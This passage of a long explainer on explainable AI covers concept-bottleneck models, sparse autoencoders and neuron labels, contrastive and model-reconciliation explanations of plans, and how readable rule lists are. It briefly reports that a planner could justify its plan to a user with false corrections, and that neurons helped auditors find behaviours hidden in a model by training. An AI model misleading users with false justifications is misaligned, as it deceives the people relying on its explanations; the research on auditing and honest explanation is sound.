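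The experiment is good evidence that leaky models can remain correctable. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that an incomplete vocabulary can only partly explain either kind of model. That is less convincing for a strict bottleneck model that uses yes-or-no concepts, because its 22 attributes determine the whole output, even if the output is poor. Someone who has checked all 22 attributes in the hybrid still does not know what the other 500 numbers contributed. A developer might reasonably choose the hybrid for its accuracy, but its explanations should mention that unnamed information also affected the result.

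### Finding features first and naming them afterwards

A developer who has no list of concepts can start from the network's own patterns. A *sparse autoencoder* is an additional network that learns to rewrite the activations of a layer as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

> activations ≈ u₁ × feature 1 + u₂ × feature 2 + …, with most of the u's equal to zero

Researchers adopted this method for language models because single neurons (a network's units) seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Its researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

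The features have no names at first. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and have a language model describe what those inputs have in common. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use such labels to convert a trained image network into a bottleneck model, called a *post hoc bottleneck*. A language model names the features and removes those that are invisible in a picture, unhelpful for the task or about the background. An algorithm then selects concepts that together reproduce the network's representation of the images as closely as possible. The new model expresses each image as a weighted sum of a few concepts, discards whatever the sum doesn't capture and classifies the image from the sum. Its average accuracy over 11 tasks was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for the opaque version. The gap was wider on skin tumours (81.39%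 against 83.18%).

This is a small drawback, given that nobody had to label the concepts by hand. But removing "background" from the vocabulary does not remove the background from what the original network computes, and the remaining scores could still carry information about it. The swapped-background test would be a sensible way to check whether they do.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, deal with a different weakness. Many post hoc methods only estimate how much each concept contributed. FaCT, short for "faithful concept traces", puts the sparse autoencoder inside the network, so that the output depends only on its concepts. It also uses special layers whose effect on any given input is equivalent to a weighted sum. Two equations then hold exactly:

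> score for a class = sum of the concepts' contributions
>
> strength of a concept = sum of the pixels' contributions

In one photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the school-bus score, and a developer can trace "yellow" back to individual pixels. Accuracy remains competitive with that of ordinary image networks. To test whether a concept picks out the same kind of thing in every image, the researchers use a separate vision model to measure how similar the highlighted parts of different images are, then subtract the similarity found for a random concept.

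The name "yellow" is a person's interpretation, and the sums would be exact even if that name were wrong. The weights also change with the input, so removing the yellow would not necessarily lower the score by 4.3%. To measure the actual change, someone has to remove the yellow and run the network again.

### Labels that do not predict behaviour

Labels often describe what activates a feature or neuron but not what it does next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does this for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label describes when it activates but doesn't mention John.

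A good description of a neuron should be enough to predict what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this in three ways on a model from the Qwen family. An AI judge read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text. The researchers also replaced neurons with simulations based on their descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neurons off. Finally, an AI system used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

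The 95% figure needs the same caution as the detector's. If a neuron fires on 5% of passages, and the judge is equally likely to be wrong whether or not it fires, half of the judge's "will fire" predictions will be wrong. Random text is also an easy comparison, so a label such as "Colorado" should be tested on passages about Utah too, and on unexpected topics, since one Colorado neuron also responded, though rarely, to tornadoes.

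### Reading single neurons again

Both studies belong to a recent reversal of opinion about neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the original evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of one language model, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

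On this view, much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons whose role has grown step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

Other studies support parts of the argument. Shone and Dunlap, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions using neurons can be as sparse as those using autoencoder features. If this holds up, developers can often skip the autoencoder, which only approximates the network.

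But a decision may involve too many readable neurons for a person to go through. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model while increasing its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, that less than one ten-thousandth of what goes on inside the leading models makes sense to researchers so far.

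### What developers have and end users still lack

Developers can already use readable neurons and features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from its long-term project of fully decomposing networks towards monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. These are tasks for people who can inspect a model's internals and change it.

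The doctor adjusting a vancomycin dose usually cannot do either. A list of active neurons would not help her, even if every label were correct. Even with concepts from her own field, she would need to know how often the model is right when it marks a concept as "present" in patients like hers. A bottleneck model comes closest to giving her control, because she can change "no dialysis" to "on dialysis" and see the new dose. But someone has to build the system that way, test that corrections work, and tell her when information outside the named concepts has affected the recommendation.

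## Answering why the system did this and not that

A bottleneck model can explain a single output, such as a dose or an X-ray grade. A delivery robot or a scheduling program produces a *plan*, a sequence of actions that each change what is possible next. People who question a plan usually have another one in mind, called the *foil*. When a caretaker asks why the robot went round the building, they mean "rather than through the corridor", so the corridor route is the foil.

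A system can answer by working out what would have happened if it had chosen the foil, the alternative the person has in mind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone asking why a vehicle took road A. If every other route would have taken longer, the system can answer that the vehicle took road A to save time. This works only if the system has the right foil and can describe, in words the person understands, what would have gone wrong.

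### Working out which alternative the person means

People rarely state the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who famously replied "because that's where the money is" when somebody asked why he robbed banks. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

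In one experiment, 200 people read short stories, including one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group of about 50 decided which alternative somebody had in mind when asking "Why did Sally open the window?" Other groups judged what was likely to happen next, which alternative was most similar to what Sally did, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead best predicted the first group's choices, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. Listeners apparently use the event itself as a clue to what surprised the questioner.

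Language models were less consistent. GPT-5.2 matched people's most common choice in 10 of 15 stories, and a small Qwen model matched it in only 5. Newer models may do better, but a system can avoid guessing by asking the user, "Do you mean instead of the corridor?"

Knowing the foil also shortens the answer. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In his example, an office agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you fetch your own card?" has six parts:

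- The agent wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, who has a coffee machine in her office, was out.
- The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop.

When someone asks "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?", the answer keeps only two reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. When the question names no alternative, or foil, Winikoff's method keeps every reason relevant to any possible foil, so the answer is longer.

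In an experiment, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, and that these increased their trust and their sense that they understood the system. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. A shorter answer may be better than a full one mainly because it does less harm.

### Finding the missing condition

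Winikoff's agents store their reasons in readable form, so a program can look them up. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for systems whose model of the task is unreadable, such as a neural network or a simulator. The method requires that a program can try out actions in that model, that users supply a set of concepts, and that a developer trains a detector for each concept on examples.

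The user proposes an alternative plan, called a foil, and the system runs it in its own model. If the foil works and costs no more than the system's plan, the system can adopt it. Otherwise the foil either fails at some step or costs more, and the user needs to know why.

One of their examples is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to reach a key. The agent's plan is to jump over a skull, at a total cost of 20. One foil is to walk left through the skull, which fails. Another is to attack the skull, an action the researchers added to the game. This works but costs at least 500. The system could replay the failed attempt, but the user might not see what on the screen caused the failure.

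The method therefore builds a *local symbolic model*, a set of conditions and costs in the user's concepts that has to match the real model only in situations close to the plan and the foil. It builds only the part that the answer needs. For a foil that fails, that part is a missing *precondition*, something that must be true before an action can work. The search has four steps:

1. Find the first action in the foil that fails. Every concept that is absent at that moment is a candidate.
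2. Sample nearby states by taking random steps from the plan or the foil, and try the same action in each.
3. Whenever the action succeeds although a candidate is absent, reject that candidate.
4. Give one of the remaining candidates as the explanation. If none remains, signal that the vocabulary is incomplete.

The program also adds the opposite of each concept, so that "no skull on the left" can be a precondition.

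We can run this search by hand. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The researchers made a variant in which the box moves only if a switch is on. Suppose a player tries to push the box with the switch off and fails. The vocabulary contains the concepts "switch is on", "wall beside the box" and "player in the top row", all absent at that moment. The program tries the same push in four nearby states.

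| State | Switch is on | Wall beside the box | Player in the top row | Push | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Succeeds | Switch, wall |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Fails | Switch, wall |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Succeeds | Switch, wall |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Succeeds | Switch |

The push succeeds in state 1 although the player is not in the top row, so being in the top row cannot be a precondition. The push fails in state 2, which rules out nothing because the search uses only successes. The push succeeds in state 4 without a wall, so a wall cannot be a precondition either. The only remaining candidate is that the switch must be on, so the explanation is "The push failed because the switch was off."

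If the vocabulary had not included the switch, state 4 would have eliminated the last candidate, and the program would have signalled that a concept was missing. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the program could then highlight the important part of the screen with a saliency map and ask the user what matters there.

The signal can come too late. If the vocabulary had not included the switch, a program that stopped after state 3 would have given the missing wall as the reason. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that because users supply the concepts, it is easy to generate explanations that feed their *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept whatever fits what they already believe. A player who already suspected that walls matter would have no reason to doubt this explanation.

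More samples usually help, but not if two concepts always occur together. In this variant, the switch is a green cell that turns pink when it is on. If a player contributes the concept "the cell is pink", no number of samples can show whether the colour or the switch makes the push possible. Only someone who knows how the game works can choose between them.

### Explaining why an alternative costs more

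A foil that works but costs too much has no failing action to explain. The program instead looks for concepts that make its actions expensive, using what Sreedharan and colleagues call an *abstract cost function*:

> cost bound (concepts, action) = lowest cost of the action in any state where all those concepts are present

Suppose the program samples attacks in several states. In states with a skull on the left, the attacks cost 500, 500 and 520, so the lower bound is 500. In states where the agent is on the lowest level, they cost 1, 500 and 520, so the bound is only 1, because there is sometimes no skull nearby. So "Attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500" is a useful explanation, but a statement about the lowest level is not.

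For a foil with several steps, the program chooses concepts for each step and adds up the bounds. Once the total exceeds the cost of the agent's plan, the program has shown that the foil is worse. It first tries at most one concept per step, then two, and so on, which tends to keep the explanation short. If even the full vocabulary gives too low a total, the program reports that a concept is missing.

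The bounds come from samples, so they can be too high. "At least 500" would be false if even one attack on a skull that the program never sampled had a value below 500.

### How confident the explanation should be

Sreedharan and colleagues attach a probability to each explanation, which they call *explanatory confidence*. Each time an action succeeds while a candidate is present, the candidate becomes more likely to be a real precondition. How much more likely depends on how common it is. With a perfect detector, the rule is

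> new odds = old odds ÷ share of nearby states where the concept is present

Suppose the odds that the switch is a precondition start at 1 to 1, and the switch is on in 25% of nearby states. Each success multiplies the odds by 4, so the three successes in the table raise them to 64 to 1, a confidence of about 98%. If the switch were on in 90% of nearby states, the same three successes would raise the confidence only to 58%, because the switch would probably have been on anyway.

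The calculation also allows for faulty detectors. Suppose the detector is wrong 1% of the time, and in a fifth state it registers the switch as off although the push works. The simple search would then eliminate the correct answer. With probabilities, confidence in that answer falls from about 98% to 44%, and further samples can restore it. In the experiments, the program dropped a candidate only when its probability fell below 1%.

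A developer can withhold explanations whose confidence falls below a threshold, and it makes sense to set the threshold higher where a wrong explanation would do more damage. But a threshold can suppress correct explanations too. For one foil in Montezuma's Revenge, the program found the right precondition and eliminated every alternative after about 100 samples, yet its confidence was only about 51% because the concept was so common.

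The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the experiments treated the concepts as independent, although many that users supplied overlapped or meant the same thing. High confidence also shows only that the explanation fits the system's model of the task. If the system chose its plan without using that model properly, the explanation could be true of the game without being the reason for the choice. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people might then trust the system more than they should. They think such explanations can still help when a person and a system are looking for a good plan together, since that requires knowing why one plan is better than another.

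### Tests in two games

The researchers collected concepts by having people play two variants of Sokoban in a browser and describe what they thought mattered for each action. Six participants supplied 25 concepts for the variant with the switch, and the researchers kept 18. Seven supplied 38 for the other variant, in which pushing the box from certain cells carried a higher penalty, and the researchers kept 32. The concepts they kept were mainly those that came up often enough in play to train a detector. The researchers chose the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves. The program found the correct explanation for every foil.

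They then asked people which explanations were more useful. In Montezuma's Revenge, 19 of 20 participants preferred an explanation that gave the missing precondition to one that only identified the failing action. For costs in Sokoban, the main text reports that 16 of 20 preferred the explanation with concepts to a list of what each action cost, but the appendix gives 14 of 20. The difference matters because, if people chose at random, at least 14 of 20 would pick a given option about 6% of the time, and at least 16 would do so only about 0.6% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the explanations' completeness at about 3.5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs. Some wanted to know more about the game, such as which actions would have worked.

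In another experiment, people played the variant with the switch themselves. Whenever they tried something impossible, the game showed them an explanation and restarted. One group read the missing precondition, while the other saw a saliency map that always highlighted the switch, among other things.

| Explanation | Players | Average time to finish | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition in words | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
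| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

The difference is large, and the comparison is fairer than most because both explanations pointed to the right part of the screen. Both groups had also learned five concepts and taken a quiz on them before they played. But the average time with saliency maps has a margin of error of about a minute either way. No group played without explanations, so the maps may have helped a little or not at all.

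The participants were students, nearly all of them graduate students, and the games were small. The detectors were more than 99% accurate on average, but detectors for concepts such as "stable kidney function" are unlikely to be that accurate. The researchers also discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those players did not report looking at the explanation. If more people ignored the maps than the sentences, the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

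The experiment also measured how well people understood the task rather than the agent. "The switch must be on" is a rule of the game, and a printed rule sheet would have helped just as much. To test whether people understand an agent, researchers have to ask them about its behaviour. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial in which 70 people without AI expertise had to identify what caused an agent's unexpected action.

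The main obstacle for developers is sampling. The program used hundreds of samples to explain a foil, which is easy in a game and feasible for a robot with a good simulator. A hospital cannot try hundreds of doses on a patient, so the explanation would be only as good as the hospital's simulation of patients.

### Correcting the user's picture

The search for a missing precondition takes no account of what the user already believes. *Model reconciliation* starts from those beliefs, as the robot did when it told the caretaker about the locked door. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turn this idea into a search for

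> the smallest set of corrections to the user's picture after which no plan in that picture is cheaper than the system's plan

Suppose the delivery robot can take three routes: 40 metres along the corridor, 90 metres around the building, or 120 metres through the loading bay. The corridor door is locked and the loading bay is blocked, so the robot goes around the building. The caretaker wrongly believes that the door is open and that the bay is clear. The program tries the possible corrections to these beliefs, starting with no corrections.

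| Corrections | Shortest route in the caretaker's picture | Does it match the robot's plan? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor, 40 metres | No |
| "The loading bay is blocked" | Corridor, 40 metres | No |
| "The door is locked" | Round the building, 90 metres | Yes |
| Both | Round the building, 90 metres | Yes |

The robot only needs to tell the caretaker that the door is locked. The caretaker still believes that the loading bay is clear, but that route would be longer anyway. If it were only 70 metres, the robot would have to mention both obstacles.

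The smallest explanation can stop justifying a plan when the user learns something new. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. A user who knows none of this thinks the tucking is unnecessary. One correction, "Fetch can drive only with its arm tucked in", is enough to justify the plan.

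Later the user learns that the torso must be low too. They still don't know that tucking in the arm lowers it, so they expect a separate step to lower it, and the plan looks wrong again. A more durable explanation is "Fetch can drive only with its torso lowered, and tucking in the arm lowers it." It corrects the user on two points, but the plan then keeps making sense whatever else they learn about how Fetch works. The extra length is worthwhile for someone who works with the robot every day, while a visitor needs only the short version. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that doctors likewise tell other doctors more than they tell patients.

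In the computer tests, how many of the differences had to be corrected depended on the problem. When a simulated user's picture differed from the planner's model in ten ways, one to three corrections were enough. A delivery problem with five differences needed four or five. The search can also be slow. In one problem it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten, because the program may have to try a huge number of combinations and work out the best plan for each.

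Every correction must also agree with the system's own model. Without that rule, a program could justify a plan with false corrections. The caretaker would accept the detour just as readily if told "The corridor is flooded" as if told "The door is locked". Chakraborti and colleagues mention this possibility and the ethical concerns it raises.

### How people explain plans to each other

Chakraborti and colleagues first tested their method only on simulated users. In a follow-up, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) studied people in a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot moves through a damaged building while a commander outside relies on an old map that does not show which paths rubble has blocked or where new ones have opened.

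In the first experiment, participants played the robot and marked changes on the commander's map to justify their routes. The 12 who had no instruction to be brief mostly marked every difference. The 10 who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest set of changes that made the route the best one. People can therefore produce minimal explanations, but they may not unless they have a reason to be brief. The maps were small, so marking everything took little effort.

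Participants were more confident that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many also wrote comments, some of which compared the route with specific alternatives or explained the drawbacks of each. This suggests combining the two methods by first correcting the false belief and then explaining why the user's own route is worse.

In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely a workable one. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations usually judged the route correctly. But everyone could ask, so the experiment does not show how well participants would have done without explanations.

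The participants also asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the route was the best one on their own map. The method assumes that people can work out the best plan from what they believe, so under that assumption these cases needed no explanation. People may have been unsure of their own calculation, or may have given up the 5 points to be safe.

A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what people expect, if that is possible. Chakraborti and colleagues measured the price of this in the rescue task:

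| Robot's choice | Average cost of the route | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The best route | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| A compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| The route the commander expects | 16 | 0 |

Taking the expected route nearly tripled the cost, which may be acceptable for a robot that brings coffee but hardly for one looking for survivors.

### When nobody knows what the user believes

The rescue experiments avoided the hardest problem, finding out what the user believes, because the researchers had drawn the commander's map and knew every error in it. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the original method assumed the system knew the user's beliefs. In practice, there is no record of what a real caretaker believes about a robot.

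*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) explains why these beliefs are hard to learn. Users may be unable to demonstrate what they expect the system to do. Even if a program learns a model of their expectations, the model may use concepts they do not have. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore argue that a system has to reconcile vocabularies as well as beliefs. For example, a caretaker who has never heard of a charging dock will learn little from the explanation "The dock is occupied."

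*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) uses probabilities to represent uncertainty about what the user believes. A statement helps to explain a conclusion only if it makes that conclusion more probable under the estimate of the user's beliefs. If the caretaker very probably thinks the door is open, the robot should mention the lock first. The robot still needs a way to estimate these beliefs, and a poor estimate will lead it to correct mistakes that the caretaker never made.

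An explanation also may not need to show that a plan is the best possible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions this requirement, partly because no algorithm can always find the best plan for systems that combine separate actions with continuous quantities, such as a battery's charge. A user who has suggested an alternative plan may be satisfied to learn that the system's plan works and is better than theirs.

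Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, infer the false belief from the question itself. Their robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently believes that the robot can see such a cup and grasp it. A language model compares the question with the robot's records in a fixed order:

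1. Does the robot have this kind of object in its database?
2. Can it perform the action after all?
3. Has it located the object in the room?
4. Is a precondition missing, or has nobody ever taught it the action?

The robot gives the first mismatch as its explanation, and the user can correct it. If the robot refuses to open a drawer because its records list the drawer as already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the program changes the record. Corrections are useful because the original method treats the system's model as correct and the user's as mistaken, while a robot with a poor view of the room is often wrong. But the program accepts the user's word, so a mistaken user can introduce an error into the records.

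The researchers tested the program on 40 situations, three times each. It explained every missing object correctly. It identified missing preconditions correctly 78.8% of the time and gave good advice about where to move the wheelchair for a better view 78.1% of the time. Many of the errors about preconditions came from the names in the robot's records. The kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. A small dictionary of such names raised the accuracy to 92.4%. A developer can easily make this fix, but a user would have no way of knowing why the robot was talking about a bag. The researchers have not yet tested the program with the people it is meant for.

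Another option is to let users keep asking questions until they have what they need. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) applies this to plans that cannot achieve every goal. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. If the parent asks "Why is dinner not in the plan?", a planning algorithm finds the smallest set of goals that cannot all be achieved together, here dinner and the match. If the parent then asks "How can I find time to cook?", the algorithm finds the smallest set of goals to give up, here the match. A language model translates the questions and answers but does not do the planning.

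The researchers gave 131 people a harder version with 19 goals and 224 such conflicts. About half chose questions from a fixed list and received standard answers, and the others talked to the language model. People in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, so the program suggested some. These suggestions made up 62% of the questions in the conversations. The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the program had interpreted 91 correctly.

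People rated the conversations as more helpful than the fixed list, but their plans were hardly better. Plans averaged 20.8 out of 27 with the conversations and 20.5 with the fixed list, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who asked more questions tended to score higher in the conversation group, but not in the fixed-list group. The conversations may have helped those who used them most, or people who worked harder at the task may also have asked more questions.

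## Writing rules short enough to follow

Telling a caretaker that the corridor door is locked explains one of the robot's detours. Someone who works with the robot every day also wants to predict its choices, and a general rule is more useful for that. Rules can be the model itself, like the three-rule alternative to COMPAS, or they can summarise another model, in which case they will not fit some of that model's decisions.

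### One small data set in two forms

Suppose the delivery robot's log contains eight deliveries. Before each one, the robot either set off at once or waited.

| Battery low | Parcel urgent | Lift busy | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Waited |
| Yes | Yes | No | Waited |
| Yes | No | Yes | Waited |
| Yes | No | No | Waited |
| No | Yes | Yes | Went |
| No | Yes | No | Went |
| No | No | Yes | Waited |
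| No | No | No | Went |

A *rule list* puts if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides the outcome:

1. If the battery is low, wait.
2. Otherwise, if the parcel is urgent, go.
3. Otherwise, if the lift is busy, wait.
4. Otherwise, go.

A *rule set* has no order. Each rule is a group of conditions that must all be true, and one matching rule is enough:

> Wait if (the battery is low) or (the parcel is not urgent and the lift is busy). If neither rule applies, go.

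Suppose the parcel is urgent, the battery is charged and the lift is busy. In the list, rule 1 does not apply and rule 2 does, so the robot goes and you can stop reading. In the set, the first rule does not apply because the battery is not low, and the second does not apply because the parcel is urgent, so the robot goes here too.

Both forms fit all eight deliveries, but the list is easier to misread. A caretaker who sees the busy lift and skips to rule 3 will expect the robot to wait, but "otherwise" in that rule also requires that the battery is not low and the parcel is not urgent. Anyone who quotes rule 3 as the reason for a decision has to write out those two conditions, while a rule from the set can be quoted alone. In a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people who had to describe a category in their own words were three times as accurate with a rule set as with a rule list.

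A *decision tree* arranges the same conditions as questions, where each answer leads to another question or to an outcome. Here the questions would be about the battery, then the parcel, then the lift. The tree's *depth* is the largest number of questions anyone has to answer, in this case three. For rule sets, *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) measures complexity by adding up the conditions in all the rules, which also gives three (1 + 2).

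### What slows readers down

Counting conditions treats them all as equally hard to read. To find out what really makes rules difficult, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rule sets about the meals that aliens like and the medicines that suit them, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed a set of practice questions. Participants did three tasks with the rules in front of them:

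- predict a meal or medicine that the rules would recommend
- check whether a given recommendation fits the rules
- decide whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of items in each conclusion (2 or 5), how often each condition appeared (2 to 5 times) and the number of newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5). In some rule sets they gave each new concept a name and its own line, and in others they wrote out its conditions wherever they were needed. For the robot, a line would define "held up" as "the lift is busy or the hall is crowded", and a rule after it would use that term.

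| Change to the rules | Extra time per question, meals | Extra time per question, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

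New concepts slowed people down most, and the effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The slowdown from new concepts surprised the researchers, since a name makes each rule shorter. But a named concept also adds a line, and the reader has to find the definition and then return to the rule. The participants had never seen these concepts before, so the result is not evidence against using words the reader already knows, such as "dialysis" for a doctor.

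None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably made up for harder rules by taking longer. A doctor on a busy ward may not have time to do that.

The task did affect accuracy. In the experiment on length, the odds of correctly answering a question about a change were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds of getting a prediction right. So if a doctor needs to know which test result would restore the old dose, it is better to write "at 1.0 or less, the recommendation returns to 1,000 mg" than to expect her to work it out from the rules.

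Designers can also shorten the explanation of a single case. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, use the example of a flower that has a scent if its leaves are spiky, its head is larger than its leaves, and it grows in water or mud. They tried grouping conditions that have the same effect, so the explanation mentions "water or mud" instead of the flower's particular habitat. They also tried removing conditions that are true of every case, such as spiky leaves when all the flowers have them.

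Just under 100 people studied examples of flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each with an explanation, then classified new ones without help. Grouping improved their accuracy, and adding removal to grouping made them faster. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. The groups were small and uneven, and the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049). Still, the result agrees with Lage's, because "water or mud" groups two conditions without giving the reader a new name to learn. With removal, the shortened rule will give the wrong answer if a flower with smooth leaves turns up later, a risk the experiment did not test.

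### Reading a rule and remembering it

Lage's participants could always look at the rules, but people at work often have to remember them. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared the two situations in *Rules or Weights?*. They trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six attributes, then summarised each network as a decision tree of depth two or three and as a list of weights showing how much each attribute counts. One group of participants saw the trees, another saw the weights, and a third saw both. The 340 participants predicted the networks' answers, sometimes with the summary on the screen and sometimes from memory.

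With the tree on the screen, people predicted 78.7% of the mushroom answers and 74.8% of the wine answers correctly. From memory, they got 63.9% right on both, where guessing would give 50%. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. For wine, they scored 72.3% from memory, better than the tree group. For mushrooms, where the attributes combine in less regular ways, the tree was better while people could see it (78.7% against 65.6%). So neither form is best for every problem. The researchers turned away 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check, so the general public would probably find both forms harder.

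Participants then tried to change one attribute so that the network would give the other answer. For wine, people with trees succeeded only 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for people with weights, even though a tree's exact thresholds should help with this task. People with trees tended to make smaller changes, probably because they remembered the thresholds and moved the value just past them. But the tree was only a summary of the network, and the network's own boundary was often somewhere else. A developer who presents a threshold from a summary as the point where a decision changes should first test it on the original model.

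### Judging a rule by what people can do with it

All these experiments measure understanding by performance, an idea that took shape in the 1980s. In 1983 the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed that learning programs should produce descriptions like those a human expert would write, in parts that a reader can take in one at a time. Michie went further with a scale of three standards. A *weak* learner improves its predictions with more data, a *strong* one also expresses what it has learned in symbols, and an *ultra-strong* one also teaches people what it has learned. A program whose rules look clear but do not improve anyone's performance would be strong at best.

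Michie left open how to measure this. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, borrowed the idea of a school reading test, in which pupils study a text and then answer questions about it. They define the comprehensibility of a program as

> the average accuracy with which people apply it to new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again

In their first experiment, 78 students who knew the logic programming language Prolog read rules about family relations and answered seven questions on each relation. The rules had neutral labels such as "p" in place of "grandparent". Some versions defined a helper concept equivalent to "parent". In general, the helper made no difference to scores. For "great-grandparent", where it cut the program from eight rules to three, it improved scores only when all the other names were meaningless too, and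 the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.09).

Students who worked out what a relation meant answered more questions correctly. For "ancestor", those who named it correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, and those who gave a wrong name averaged 3.08. A program's length doesn't fully determine how hard it is to understand. "Ancestor" was the hardest relation, although its program was half as long as the longest one. Its definition refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor.

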